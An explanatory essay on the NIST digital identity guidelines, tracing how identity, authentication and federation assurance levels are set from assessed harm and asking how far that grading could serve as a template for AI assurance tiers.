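# Digital identity assurance levels as a template for AI assurance tiers

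## What an assurance level is, and what an AI tier would have to grade

An assurance level is a named step on a scale of justified confidence, and each step has a fixed set of requirements. People use these levels when they must act on a claim they cannot inspect themselves. *Enhancing Trust in Inter-Organisational Data Sharing* (2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which one party makes a claim, an outside party audits and vouches for it, and a relying party decides whether to act on it. If there is no outside party, the first party vouches for itself. Assurance levels are used mainly in identity checking, though car safety and cloud security also have graded schemes.

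*Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Proud-Madruga et al., 2025) sets out the current US federal system for digital identity, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as Special Publication 800-63, Revision 4. Federal agencies must apply it to their online services, except for national security systems. State governments and private firms may also choose to adopt it. It covers only individual people and does not explicitly address machines that log in to other machines, so AI governance might borrow its way of grading, but not a method for identifying AI agents.

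### One person opens an account

Suppose a woman applies online for a federal benefit. The agency sends her to a credential service provider, a company that checks identities and issues or registers the means of logging in. The company asks her, now called an applicant, for identity evidence, such as a passport, and for details such as her name and date of birth. According to NIST's *Digital Identity Model*, the company then determines which one person the details identify, checks that the evidence is genuine and accurate, and checks the details themselves. This process is called identity proofing.

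If it succeeds, she becomes a subscriber, and the company opens an account for her and registers one or more authenticators to it. An authenticator is what she logs in with, and under the guidelines it must contain a secret, such as a password or a cryptographic key stored on a device. Authentication factors come in three types: something the user knows, something she has and something she is. Multi-factor authentication needs two different types, so a PIN and a password count as one factor because she knows both.

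A month later she returns to change the bank account the agency pays into. The agency asks her to log in, and she is now a claimant. A verifier checks that she controls the authenticator and that it belongs to an active account. An identity provider, which manages logins for other organisations, then sends the agency a message with the result and any personal details the agency needs. NIST calls this message an assertion, and calls passing identity and login results between organisations federation. The agency checks the assertion and opens the session. It is the relying party because it acts on checks that others have made. One company often fills the roles of credential service provider, verifier and identity provider.

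This sequence can go wrong in several places. An impostor may enrol under the woman's name, a thief may steal her authenticator and take over the account, or an attacker may forge or replay the assertion. NIST has a separate scale for each kind of error, and each scale runs from 1 to 3. NIST's *Digital Identity Risk Management* defines them in nearly these terms:

- The identity assurance level (IAL) reflects how confident one can be that an applicant really holds the identity she claims.
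- The authentication assurance level (AAL) reflects how confident one can be that the person logging in is the one who registered the authenticator.
- The federation assurance level (FAL) reflects how far the agency can rely on the assertion that carries identity and login results to it.

A service can need different levels on the three scales. In one of NIST's own examples, the harm from an error is low, which points to IAL1 and FAL1, but users can see personal information, and that alone raises the login requirement to AAL2. The levels don't measure whether the woman is entitled to the benefit. The agency decides that, and she could pass every check at the highest level and still not be entitled to it.

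### From one scale to three

Digital identity assurance levels take their definition of assurance from *E-Authentication Guidance for Federal Agencies* (Bolten, 2003). The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management policy for federal agencies, issued it as memorandum M-04-04 on 16 December 2003. The memorandum defined assurance as the degree of confidence in the vetting process that established the identity of the person who received the credential, and the degree of confidence that whoever uses the credential is that same person. It combined the two into a single level of assurance (LoA) with four steps, from "little or no confidence" in the asserted identity to "very high confidence".

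The first part of the definition concerns confidence in the vetting process. An agency has no independent way to know who an applicant is, so it judges how good the vetting was and uses that as a proxy for whether the identity is correct. Identity levels are workable mostly because of this substitution. Anyone adapting them to another field should examine it most closely, because it holds only as long as a good procedure reliably produces a true answer.

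In his memorandum, Bolten told agencies how to choose a level and left the technology to NIST. NIST issued the first technical requirements in June 2004 as the original SP 800-63, *Electronic Authentication Guideline* (Burr and Dodson, 2004). Burr, Dodson and colleagues (2011) updated the guideline to cover newer authenticators and kept the four levels. Their 2013 revision made substantive changes only to registration and the issuing of credentials (Burr, Dodson and colleagues, 2013).

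Revision 3, published in June 2017, split the single scale into IAL, AAL and FAL. According to NIST's *Change Log*, the reason was a growing need to treat the strength of a login separately from confidence in a claimed identity. Its example is strong pseudonymous login, where a service may need to be very sure that the same person has returned without needing to know who that person is. A single scale suits such a service poorly. OMB's *M-19-17 Enabling Mission Delivery through Improved Identity, Credential, and Access Management* withdrew the 2003 memorandum in 2019. Revision 4 followed in July 2025, after almost four years of work, two public drafts and, by NIST's count, nearly 6,000 comments. Its additions include metrics for continually checking how an organisation's identity system performs and controls against forged media such as deepfakes.

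Federal policy used one number for two kinds of confidence for about fourteen years before it stopped. That precedent is relevant to anyone drafting a single AI tier.

### What there is to test in an AI system

Suppose the same agency adds an AI assistant to its benefits site. It licenses a language model from a developer, writes instructions for it, filters its answers and connects it to the claims database. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, distinguishes an AI model from an AI system. The model is the program that turns inputs into outputs. The system is the model together with the other components, such as content filters and a user interface, that make it an application people can use. One model can be part of many systems. An assistant that only explains the rules may run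 on the same model as one that can change a claimant's bank details, but the harm each could do is very different.

A test result describes an AI system as it was configured for that test. The Singapore agenda warns that outcomes may depend substantially on how testers set up the system, what tools and memory it has, and how they run the evaluation. It therefore asks testers to report the system version, the environment, the success criteria and the elicitation procedure, which is how they tried to bring out the model's full ability through prompts, tools or further training.

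*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses "evaluations" broadly, for systematic assessments of a model's or system's performance, capabilities, vulnerability or potential impacts. One narrower kind, the capability evaluation, tests what a model can do, including harmful things it might help with, such as writing working attack code. Another, adversarial testing (often called red-teaming), deliberately tries to make a system or its safeguards fail. Safeguards are measures that limit harm, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filters, monitoring and access limits. A common attack is the jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past safeguards and draw out harmful content.

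The two kinds of test can give results that seem to conflict for the same product. A capability evaluation run with the filters off may find that the model can help with a cyberattack, while adversarial testers working with the filters on may fail to get that help. Both findings would be correct, because the first is about the model and the second is about how the system performed against those testers on that day.

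A safety case ties such findings together in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The method comes from safety-critical engineering. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces its formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965, and stresses that engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system. For AI, *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) distinguishes several types of argument. An "inability" argument is that the system cannot cause the harm. A "control" argument is that the system could cause the harm but safeguards contain it, and a "trustworthiness" argument is that the system could cause the harm but can be trusted not to. Capability evaluations are the natural evidence for inability, and adversarial testing for control.

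Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that safety cases are difficult to transfer to AI. In aviation and nuclear engineering, safety cases rely on well-specified system boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, and modern AI systems have none of these. The same objection applies to any fixed level attached to an AI product.

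### Harm, control strength and rigour of evidence

"Assurance" means different things in the two fields. In 2003, OMB used it to mean a degree of confidence, while the Singapore agenda uses it for the broader process of determining whether a system performs as intended. "Level" is even less precise. If a vendor tells the benefits agency that its assistant is "level 3", this could mean that the assistant could do serious damage, that it has strong safeguards, or that somebody has examined it closely. An assistant can rate high on one of these and low on either of the others.

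NIST has agencies rate the severity of possible harm as low, moderate or high, separately for each group of users. On an online tax service, for example, an intruder who gets in as an ordinary taxpayer can look at one person's return, while one who gets in as an administrator can create new users and assign privileges. The nearest AI counterpart is a risk threshold, a point at which a developer or regulator has decided in advance that something must happen. The Singapore agenda's example is a system that can substantially assist malicious users with cyberattacks, which might count as an unacceptable risk. Crossing the threshold shows that safeguards are needed, but not whether the developer has built any.

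Most people would expect a security level to indicate the strength of controls. AAL2 requires multi-factor authentication and AAL3 requires logins that resist phishing, and a relying party can tell the difference without knowing what the service is for. AI safeguards also vary in strength. A developer that hosts a model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off an account. Once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make the model work, anyone can download them, and the safeguards that ship with them are relatively easy to remove. A scale of control strength should therefore put a hosted model and a model with published weights on different levels, even if they are equally capable.

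Rigour of evidence concerns how anyone knows that the controls work. Two credential service providers may both claim IAL2, but there is more reason to believe the one whose records an outside assessor has checked than the one that only vouches for itself. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale for this alone. Its AI Assurance Levels, from 1 to 4, grade confidence in the findings of an audit of a leading AI company. (NIST's authentication scale is also abbreviated AAL, an overlap that Brundage and colleagues call unintentional.) At AI Assurance Level 1, auditors typically spend a few weeks on one system and take the company's statements largely at face value. At AI Assurance Level 4, which is not yet feasible, they would verify continuously and could detect deliberate deception. Even the most rigorous audit on the scale could produce a very well-supported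 finding that a company's safeguards are poor.

This three-way division is an analytical aid that does not come from NIST, and working schemes blur it. The identity levels link harm to control strength. An agency's estimate of impact determines the initial level, which sets the baseline controls that apply before any adjustment. NIST describes the levels as "baseline control sets" and concedes that no such set could cover every risk an organisation will face. The levels give much less structure to rigour of evidence. Relying parties must review the statements in which providers record their deviations from the guidelines, and agency officials should ask providers for documentation. But none of the three scales measures how closely anyone examined a provider's actual practice, and much of that is left to assessors.

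Identity proofing is also both a control and a source of evidence. Checking a passport yields evidence about the applicant and keeps impostors out, because an applicant who fails the check gets no account. Evaluating a model also yields evidence, but it protects people only if somebody acts on the result by adding a safeguard, restricting access or deciding not to deploy.

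## How the harm of an error sets the required level

An agency that follows the identity guidelines chooses an assurance level before it chooses any technology. It estimates how much damage would follow if the wrong person got into the service, then uses a fixed mapping to convert that estimate into a level. The mapping first appeared as a small table in Bolten's 2003 memorandum, M-04-04. Revision 4 of the guidelines keeps the principle but changes the categories of harm, how agencies combine them, and what agencies do after they reach an initial level.

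### The 2003 table and its rule

Bolten told agencies to assess the risks of the service, map those risks to a level, select technology from NIST's guidance for that level, validate after launch that the system achieved the level, and reassess periodically. To map risks to a level, an agency rates each of six categories of harm that a login error might cause as low, moderate or high, or as not applicable if an error would cause no measurable harm of that kind. For financial loss, low means an insignificant loss to any party, moderate means a serious one, and high means a severe or catastrophic one. The agency then compares its ratings with the table, which gives the greatest impact that each level can cover.

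| Category of harm | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inconvenience, distress or damage to standing or reputation | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Financial loss or agency liability | Low | Moderate | Moderate | High |
| Harm to agency programmes or public interests | n/a | Low | Moderate | High |
| Unauthorised release of sensitive information | n/a | Low | Moderate | High |
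| Personal safety | n/a | n/a | Low | Moderate or high |
| Civil or criminal violations | n/a | Low | Moderate | High |

A cell marked "n/a" means that the level is unsuitable for a service that could cause any harm of that kind. For example, Level 1 is suitable for a service that could cause brief embarrassment or a trivial loss of money, but not for one that could cause even a limited release of sensitive information.

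To apply the table, the agency goes through the categories one at a time and finds, for each, the lowest level whose ceiling covers the impact it has assessed. The highest of these results is the required level. If *i(c)* is the assessed impact in category *c*, and *m(c, L)* is the ceiling for that category at level *L*, then:

required level = max over all *c* of [ min { *L* : *m(c, L)* ≥ *i(c)* } ]

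Bolten worded the rule differently, defining the required level as the lowest one whose profile covers every category of harm. Both versions always give the same level, because none of the table's limits on harm decrease as the level rises.

Suppose the benefits agency decides that an impostor could cause a moderate financial loss and a moderate release of sensitive information, but no harm in the other four categories. Level 2 is enough for the financial loss, but the release of information needs Level 3 because Level 2 covers only a low impact in that category. The service needs the higher of the two levels, which is Level 3.

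The resulting level is a minimum. A moderate financial loss appears under both Level 2 and Level 3, and Bolten told agencies to use the context to decide when a rating fits more than one level. An agency could therefore choose Level 3 because of the financial loss alone.

A single category of harm can also determine the required level. In Bolten's example, misuse of a user's credentials during a medical procedure creates a risk of serious injury or death, which requires Level 4 even if every other consequence is minimal. The safety row requires Level 4 even for a moderate impact, which includes a limited risk of an injury that needs medical treatment.

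The table gives an exact answer, but the ratings that go into it are much less exact. Bolten admitted that risk analysis is "to some extent a subjective process". Words like "serious" and "minor" depend on context, and he expected their meaning to become more definite as agencies gained experience. In the meantime, he advised agencies to consider too many scenarios rather than too few. Two agencies could agree on every fact about a service and still disagree about whether a leak of its data would be limited or serious, which is the difference between Level 2 and Level 3.

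### Revision 4's five steps

ATARC's *Implementation Guide* (2026), written by a working group of government and industry practitioners, describes the move from Revision 3 to Revision 4 as a shift from a linear selection process to a continuous cycle. The cycle is not entirely new, since Bolten's steps already included reassessment. The work between the first rating and the final choice has grown the most.

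The agency first defines the service. Temoshok and colleagues require a written description of the service's mission, its legal obligations, the data it handles, its user groups and what each group can do. The agency also lists everyone whom a failure could hurt, including people who never log in. For example, if an intruder got into the controls of a power plant, people living nearby could lose their electricity or suffer environmental damage. The description also includes an estimate of the identity evidence users are likely to have.

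The second step is the impact assessment. For each user group, the agency imagines an intruder who has got in as a member of that group and rates the harm to each affected party in five categories:

- disruption of the agency's mission
- damage to reputation or trust
- information reaching people who have no right to it
- lost money or new liabilities
- deaths, or threats to safety, health or the environment

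Civil and criminal violations no longer have their own category, and environmental health has been added. The agency still rates limited effects low, serious effects moderate, and severe or catastrophic effects high. It then combines these ratings into a single rating for the user group.

In the third step, the agency converts that rating into initial levels and their baseline controls. A low rating gives level 1 on each scale, a moderate rating gives level 2, and a high rating gives level 3. For federation, however, a high rating can lead to FAL2 or FAL3, depending on how the agency judges the risk that an attacker will compromise the identity provider.

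Agencies therefore use one rating for all three scales. Earlier versions treated the scales more separately. Revision 3 had flowcharts for selecting the levels, and under an earlier draft of Revision 4, in a copy hosted by OpenID Foundation Japan, agencies still had to assess failures of proofing, authentication and federation separately. Under the final text, they assess what an intruder could do once inside, however he got there. This makes some sense, because if a thief redirects a woman's benefit payments, she loses the same money whether he enrolled under her name or stole her phone.

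The three levels can still differ, because the agency also asks whether it needs each function at all. A service that needs no personal information needs no identity proofing, so it has no IAL, whatever its rating. Legal requirements can also affect the levels. A 2014 executive order is one reason services that give citizens online access to personal data need at least AAL2. The General Services Administration's *Digital Identity Risk Assessment Playbook* (2020, updated for Revision 4 in June 2025) gives the example of an application where members of the public enter their own health information for their own reference. Nobody needs to verify the information, so there is no IAL, but the login has to meet AAL2. The combined rating has the drawback of not recording which kind of failure would cause the harm, so any difference between the levels has to come from exceptions like these or from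 the next step.

### Harm from the checks themselves

Up to this point the agency has considered only the harm that an identity system could prevent, which NIST calls the first dimension of risk. The second is the harm that the system itself causes. An eligible applicant without the right documents may fail identity proofing and never get her benefit, or may give up halfway. If a company keeps copies of passports, thieves could steal them. M-04-04 dealt with such burdens mainly under costs and benefits, and suggested that an agency consider a lower level along with other safeguards if a solution was too burdensome. Revision 4 addresses these burdens in a separate step, called tailoring.

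A Social Security Administration (SSA) fraud check on telephone claims caused the second kind of harm in 2025, although the check was not one of NIST's levels. The SSA held certain benefit claims for three days while it ran a fraud-detection tool. According to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA changes phone fraud policies after finding very little fraud* (2025), the checks slowed the processing of retirement claims by 25% and found two claims with a high probability of fraud out of more than 110,000. The SSA dropped the hold. The check may have deterred some fraud, but it is hard to see how that could justify delaying everybody else.

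In tailoring, an agency must assess the controls it has provisionally chosen for at least privacy, customer experience and threat resistance. The customer experience assessment includes whether people without particular documents or devices can still get access. The threat resistance assessment covers whether the controls would stop the attackers this service actually faces. Temoshok and colleagues mention benefits programmes where the threat may come from relatives, and a relative may well have access to the applicant's passport and phone. After these assessments, the agency can raise or lower a level, change individual controls or leave everything as it is.

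If an agency can't implement a baseline control, or judges that something else would reduce the risk enough, it can use a substitute, called a compensating control, that should address the same risk as far as practicable. For example, if many of the people a payment service is meant to serve lack strong identity documents, the agency could accept weaker ones and review transactions more strictly. An impostor would then find it easier to open an account but harder to withdraw money. The agency has to record the compensating control, its reasons for using it, how comparable it is to the original control, and any remaining risk.

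Agencies add supplemental controls for threats that the baseline doesn't cover. An agency that sees many fraudulent applications might ask for an extra piece of identity evidence. Another might stay at AAL2 but allow only phishing-resistant logins, although the baseline only requires the provider to offer one. Extra checks can also exclude people, so the agency must put supplemental controls through the same assessments as its other controls.

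All of this goes into the Digital Identity Acceptance Statement. For its own service, an agency must include at least:

- the results of the initial impact assessment
- the levels it first arrived at
- the final levels, with reasons for any difference
- every compensating control, with its comparability or remaining risk
- every supplemental control

If the agency changes a level or a control to save money, it must also record that in its acceptance statement, along with any relevant information from its providers' own statements. The level alone no longer describes what a service does. Two services can both report IAL2 but use different controls, so anyone comparing them needs the acceptance statements to see the difference.

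In the fifth step, continuous evaluation, the agency checks how well these choices work in practice. NIST recommends that agencies track how many people pass identity proofing, how many fail and at which stage, how many abandon it, how much fraud gets through and how long complaints take to resolve. Agencies then use the findings to adjust the controls. For example, an agency that learns some applicants lack the fast internet connection needed for remote proofing might offer appointments at a post office or community centre. GSA advises reassessing the risks every year, more often where the impact is higher, and again whenever the service changes significantly.

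NIST's pass and fail rates can be hard to interpret, though, because they count impostors as well as legitimate users. A rising failure rate could mean that the controls are stopping more impostors or that they are stopping more legitimate users. NIST also suggests a rate adjusted for suspected fraud, but someone has to decide which failures look suspicious. The SSA had this difficulty with telephone requests to change bank details. Its tools flagged more than 20,000 Social Security numbers in about a month, and up to 72% of the people behind flagged transactions didn't try again. A spokesperson took this as a strong sign that many of the attempts were not legitimate, but Nextgov/FCW pointed out that some of those people may have been real claimants who gave up.

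### When an agency misjudges the harm

The mapping works only if an agency can say beforehand what an intruder could do. This is reasonable to expect for most online services, because an account comes with limited permissions. The agency can list the transactions the account allows and consider how each might hurt someone. Such a list is much harder to draw up for a general-purpose AI model, because people can put it to uses that its developer never listed. But even with a complete list of transactions, an agency can get the rating badly wrong.

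The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) rated the risk of a login error as low, both for itself and for taxpayers, when it set up Get Transcript, an online service that gave taxpayers copies of their tax records. *Improved Tax Return Filing and Tax Account Access Authentication Processes and Procedures* (2015), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), reports that the IRS therefore required only one authentication factor. Users entered personal details and answered questions drawn from credit reports and similar sources, but a thief could find much of that information elsewhere. In May 2015 IRS security staff noticed a backlog of undeliverable confirmation emails, and a week later the IRS took the service offline. It estimated that intruders had made 615,000 attempts, of which 334,000 succeeded. TIGTA's *Improvements Are Needed to Strengthen IRS's Electronic Authentication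 Process Controls* (2016) gives a later estimate of 724,000 accounts.

The auditors concluded that the risk had been high and that the service needed multi-factor authentication at Level 3. The IRS's definition of "low" helps explain the mistake. A low rating meant that an impostor was unlikely to obtain and use the information, and that controls were in place to stop or at least slow him. The IRS therefore counted on its controls when it rated the risk, and then used the rating to decide how strong those controls had to be. M-04-04 required agencies to identify the risks inherent in a transaction first, "regardless of its authentication technology", and then choose the login.

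Some of the harm also fell outside the service. Get Transcript only displayed records, but the IRS believed that thieves may have gathered them to file fraudulent tax returns the following year. A false return based on someone's real records is harder to detect. An assessor who looked only at what users could do on the site might easily have missed that harm. Revision 4 tells agencies to consider the broader business process around a service, which should help if the assessors know that process well.

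An agency can also rate a system correctly and still not apply the controls the rating requires. In a later audit, TIGTA found that the IRS still used single-factor logins for e-Services, another group of its online applications, although the agency had concluded in its 2011 and 2015 assessments that e-Services needed multi-factor authentication.

### Likelihood, scale and the worst category

Bolten defined risk as a function of potential harm and its likelihood, but his table rates only the harm, except in the safety and legal categories, whose definitions mention risk. In the other categories, a harm that might happen once in a century gets the same rating as an equally severe one that might happen every week.

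His examples suggest that he knew this was too rigid. In three of them, an agency worker can see sensitive personal information about clients. The first works on controlled agency premises, where technical limits keep outsiders off the system, and needs Level 2. The second works in a restricted federal building but connects over the internet, and needs Level 3. The third is an investigator who uses a laptop in clients' homes and workplaces, and she needs Level 4. Bolten described the potential impact of a release in her case as "only a moderate" one, for which the table requires Level 3, but he chose a higher level because her laptop and connections were vulnerable, which made a break-in more likely. In a fourth example, a beneficiary changes her address on the Social Security website. Bolten saw a moderate risk of releasing personal data but accepted Level 2, without explaining why he departed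 from the table.

Agencies therefore use judgement to account for likelihood. In Revision 4 they do this mainly in the threat assessment, where an agency may lower a level if its environment is less dangerous than usual. This is more orderly than Bolten's exceptions because the agency must document its reasons, but there is still no formula for the decision.

The rule doesn't account for scale either. It uses only the worst category, so moderate harm in five categories counts the same as in one. It also doesn't count victims, although a leak that would moderately harm one person could affect ten people or, as with Get Transcript, hundreds of thousands. Agencies can account for scale only when they set the ratings. Bolten did so for clients who update their bank details, where the financial impact on the agency was low in each case but could be moderate in total. In Revision 4, Temoshok and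 colleagues say that agencies should consider the number of people affected, and they let several low-impact safety events add up to a moderate rating, but they don't say how many.

Still, there is a good argument for letting the worst category decide, because it prevents an agency from offsetting a risk of death with a low score for reputation. Revision 4 no longer requires this. An agency may use the highest rating, which NIST calls the high-water mark, a weighted average, or another method that suits its mission. Suppose an agency scores low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3, and a service rates high for safety and low in the other four categories. The high-water mark is 3, which leads to IAL3. An average with equal weights is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1) ÷ 5 = 1.4, which rounds to low and leads to IAL1. The agency must document its method and apply it consistently to all its services, but another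 agency could choose a different one. For harms as serious as death, the high-water mark seems clearly safer.

### Choosing a level for each group of users

Applying a worst-case rule to a whole service at once would be very expensive. Almost every service has administrators who could do severe damage, so everyone would have to meet the highest level. Rating each user group separately avoids this. An administrator might need IAL3, which involves an on-site session with a trained member of the provider's staff, while someone who only checks the status of a claim goes through a much lighter process. NIST also mentions people who make a one-off payment as guests. The payment system as a whole may have a moderate security rating because it handles financial data, but guests may need less identity checking because they have no lasting account for anyone to steal.

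GSA also asks whether all users need accounts. Some people use a government service once a year or less. If the agency lets them submit a form without creating an account, it has no login to protect for them and fewer personal details to lose.

Rating user groups separately works only if users in one group can't gain the access of another. If an attacker can start from an ordinary account and acquire an administrator's powers, the low rating for ordinary users was wrong. The same problem can arise between services. Anyone who had created an account and got into Get Transcript could go on to the IRS application for identity protection PINs, which are meant to protect victims of identity theft, without proving their identity again. TIGTA found that the IRS had never assessed the login risk of the PIN application. Managers knew that the application called for multi-factor authentication, but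 they thought this would further burden the victims. That concern is legitimate, and under Revision 4 an agency could lower a level because of it, but only after completing the assessment. The agency would then have to state the remaining risk in its acceptance statement. The auditors believed an assessment would have shown that the danger to victims outweighed the inconvenience.

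## The three identity scales and what each level demands

Until NIST split the single scale in 2017, an agency couldn't require a strong login without also requiring a careful identity check. Once an agency has chosen its levels, a provider has to build a service that meets them.

### Why one scale became three

NIST argued against a single scale because some services need strong login security for users who remain pseudonymous. Suppose an inspector general's office runs a website where government employees can report wrongdoing. One employee files a report under an invented name and returns over several months to answer questions. The office must be very sure that the person who returns is the one who filed the report, because an intruder could read the correspondence and work out who the employee is. But the office doesn't need the employee's real name, and she might not report anything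 if it asked for one.

On the old scale, her account would have been at a low level however strong her login was, because nobody had checked her identity. To raise the level, the office would have had to ask for documents such as her passport. Revision 3 let the office require a strong login without any identity proofing.

Richer and Johansson (2018), in *Vectors of Trust*, proposed a more radical change. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, issued their proposal as RFC 8485. (Richer is also a co-author of the federation volume of Revision 4.) They too use the example of a whistle-blower with a strong credential, and they add that one group's level 2 may not be comparable to another's. Their format therefore has no overall level. It reports four things separately:

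- how strongly anyone has vetted the person's identity (P)
- what she logs in with (C)
- how the provider issues, replaces and revokes that credential (M)
- how the assertion travels to the relying party (A)

With the default values in the standard, the whistle-blower's login might read "P1.Cf.Ac". P1 means that she supplied her own details, possibly under a pseudonym, and that they have stayed consistent. Cf means that her key is in sealed hardware. Ac means that the assertion was signed and sent through a back channel rather than through her browser. Without an M value, the identity provider makes no claim about how it manages her credential, and the office must not assume a default.

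Even within one component, the office must not assume that 2 is better than 1 unless the framework that defines the values ranks them that way. Richer and Johansson recommend letters for values that have no natural order. A fingerprint checked on a phone and a key in a hardware token are different kinds of protection, and a vector can report both.

Vectors keep information that a level discards, and each relying party can decide which parts of it matter. Levels are easy to use. Richer and Johansson concede that a relying party can process a single number trivially. An agency that asks for "AAL2 or higher" can accept an AAL3 login without further thought. NIST's mapping from harm to level also depends on ranks. A moderate rating can map to level 2, but mapping it to a set of unranked letters would require someone to decide which combinations are good enough, which would recreate levels. Richer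 and Johansson expect some frameworks to publish such a mapping. Ranked scales seem the better choice for a rule that every federal agency has to apply, while vectors suit a relying party with enough expertise to write its own rules.

Revision 4 partly treats assurance as a vector of separate levels. For every federated login, the identity provider must tell the agency the IAL, AAL and FAL separately or state that it makes no claim about the IAL or AAL. Temoshok and colleagues specify that an agency can't treat a missing IAL as IAL1. A provider that offers several ways to reach IAL2 must also record which one each person used and make that record available to the agencies that rely on the provider.

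### What identity proofing requires

Revision 4 has a separate volume for each scale. In the identity proofing volume, Temoshok and colleagues grade identity evidence as fair, strong or superior. The grade depends on how carefully the issuer checked the person, how well a provider can check the evidence, and whether the evidence can be matched to the applicant.

Fair evidence includes accounts at banks that have a legal duty to identify their customers. Strong evidence must include a facial image or another biometric characteristic, and its issuer must follow written procedures under regular outside oversight. Superior evidence, such as an electronic passport, also contains data digitally signed by the issuer, and the issuer must have enrolled the person in an attended session.

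| | IAL1 | IAL2 | IAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | One piece, fair or better | One superior, two strong, or one strong and one fair | Same as IAL2 |
| Setting | Remote or on-site, attended or unattended | Same as IAL1 | On-site and attended only |
| Evidence matched to the applicant | One piece | Every piece, or only the strongest if on-site and attended | The strongest piece, by face or another biometric |
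| Biometric sample | Optional | Optional | Provider must collect and keep one |

At all three levels, the provider must check that the evidence is genuine and compare the applicant's core details, including a government identifier such as a Social Security number, with a reliable source. It must also check that she isn't recorded as dead.

The provider then has to match the evidence to the person who presented it. At IAL1 it can do this by sending a code to an address or phone number linked to the evidence, making a tiny payment into her bank account and asking her for the amount, having her log in to a related account, or comparing her face with a photograph. The provider can no longer use questions about her personal history for this purpose.

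IAL2 has three routes, and NIST recommends that providers offer more than one. In the biometric route, software compares the applicant's face or another characteristic with the evidence. In the digital route, she shows that she controls an account or a digital credential. In the non-biometric route, a trained employee compares her face with the photograph, or the provider posts a code to an address it has confirmed with an authoritative source. A code posted to an address in the contiguous United States is valid for up to 21 days.

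IAL3 requires the same documents as IAL2 but adds an on-site, attended session. On-site means the provider controls the place and the devices, and attended means a trained member of the provider's staff, whom NIST calls a proofing agent, takes part. The agent can appear by video on the provider's own kiosk, but a video call to the applicant's laptop counts as remote. The agent also checks for putty or glue on the face or finger that supplies the biometric sample. The applicant must receive or register her first authenticator in an attended on-site session too. If that happens on another occasion, the provider compares her with the sample it kept.

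(The volume isn't fully consistent about IAL3. Its detailed requirements say that the provider must match the strongest piece of evidence to the applicant, while its summary table says all of it.)

For people who can't meet the standard requirements at IAL1 or IAL2, NIST recommends that providers offer a trusted referee, someone trained to make a judgement about an individual case. Providers can also let another person, proofed to at least the same level, vouch for the applicant. Two people at IAL2 may therefore have reached that level in quite different ways. Providers must design their options to give "comparable assurance in aggregate", but NIST doesn't set a measure for this.

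### The numerical limits

NIST sets maximum error rates for several of the automated checks used in proofing.

| Check | Error | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing one applicant with one piece of evidence | Accepting the wrong person | 1 in 10,000 |
| | Rejecting the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Searching a database for an existing enrolment | Reporting a false match | 1 in 1,000 searches |
| Detecting spoofs in remote biometric capture | Accepting an impostor's spoof | Under 7% |
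| Scanning a physical document | Accepting a fraudulent one | 10% |
| | Rejecting a genuine one | 10% |

A face-matching system can confuse two people only once in 10,000 comparisons, while a document scanner can accept one fake in ten, because the two rates are based on different kinds of people. A false match rate covers what NIST calls a "zero-effort impostor", someone who isn't trying to look like anyone else. The rates for spoofs and fraudulent documents cover people trying to deceive the system. In the authentication volume, Temoshok and colleagues say that one reason not to rely on biometrics alone is that the false match rate doesn't account for active impersonation.

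Suppose an attacker needs to get both a fake document and a spoofed face past a provider that only just meets the limits. If the two checks failed independently, seven in 1,000 attempts would succeed (0.10 × 0.07 = 0.007). The real figure could be higher, because someone who can forge a good document may also be good at spoofing faces, or lower, because the provider also compares the details with official records and runs other fraud checks.

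The scanning limits can also be hard on legitimate applicants. A provider that scanned a million genuine documents could reject 100,000 of them and still comply. The limits apply only to images of physical documents, and a provider that reads a signed chip relies on cryptography instead.

Biometric matching in proofing can perform at most 25% worse for any demographic group than for the whole population. For example, if a system wrongly rejects 0.6% of all applicants, it can wrongly reject no more than 0.75% of any group. Providers must consider sex, age and skin tone where these affect performance, and they can't set a different matching threshold for each group. Independent organisations must test the matching and spoof-detection software periodically, and the provider must publish the results.

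False matches become more likely as a face database grows, so a provider that searches for duplicate enrolments must test the search on a database at least 90% as large as the one it uses or plans to use. If the search finds a match, a person must review it before the provider refuses the applicant, who may have a twin who has already enrolled.

### Injected and forged media

A spoof is an object, such as a photograph or mask, that an attacker presents to a camera or sensor. In an injection attack, the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds a forged image or video into the connection between the applicant's device and the provider. Generative AI has made these forgeries cheaper and more convincing. Temoshok and colleagues consider every form of remote proofing vulnerable, including a live video call with an agent.

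Providers that capture documents or faces remotely must look for signs that the media didn't come from a real camera, such as virtual-camera software or a modified phone. They must also analyse everything the applicant submits for signs of tampering. On a video call, the agent must make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object in front of her face, which may cause visible errors in a forged video. NIST recommends authenticating the camera or device where possible.

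NIST sets no maximum error rate for these defences. The provider must test its image-analysis software on genuine media and on available forgeries, record how many forgeries it misses, and give the result to agencies that ask. A provider could miss half of the forgeries in its test and still meet this requirement, as long as it disclosed the figure. A limit would be hard to set because the result depends on which forgeries the tester has collected, and attackers can keep making better ones. NIST admits that spoof detection and live document capture can't stop every attack of this kind.

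### What a login requires

The authentication scale takes the enrolled account as given and grades only the login.

| | AAL1 | AAL2 | AAL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors | One | Two | Two |
| Authenticators | Any permitted type, including a password alone | A physical authenticator with a password or biometric, or one that combines both factors | A cryptographic key that can't be exported, with a password or biometric |
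| Phishing resistance | Not required | Provider must offer it | Required |
| Synced passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Maximum session | 30 days (recommended) | 24 hours (recommended) | 12 hours (required) |
| Maximum inactivity | No set limit | 1 hour (recommended) | 15 minutes (recommended) |

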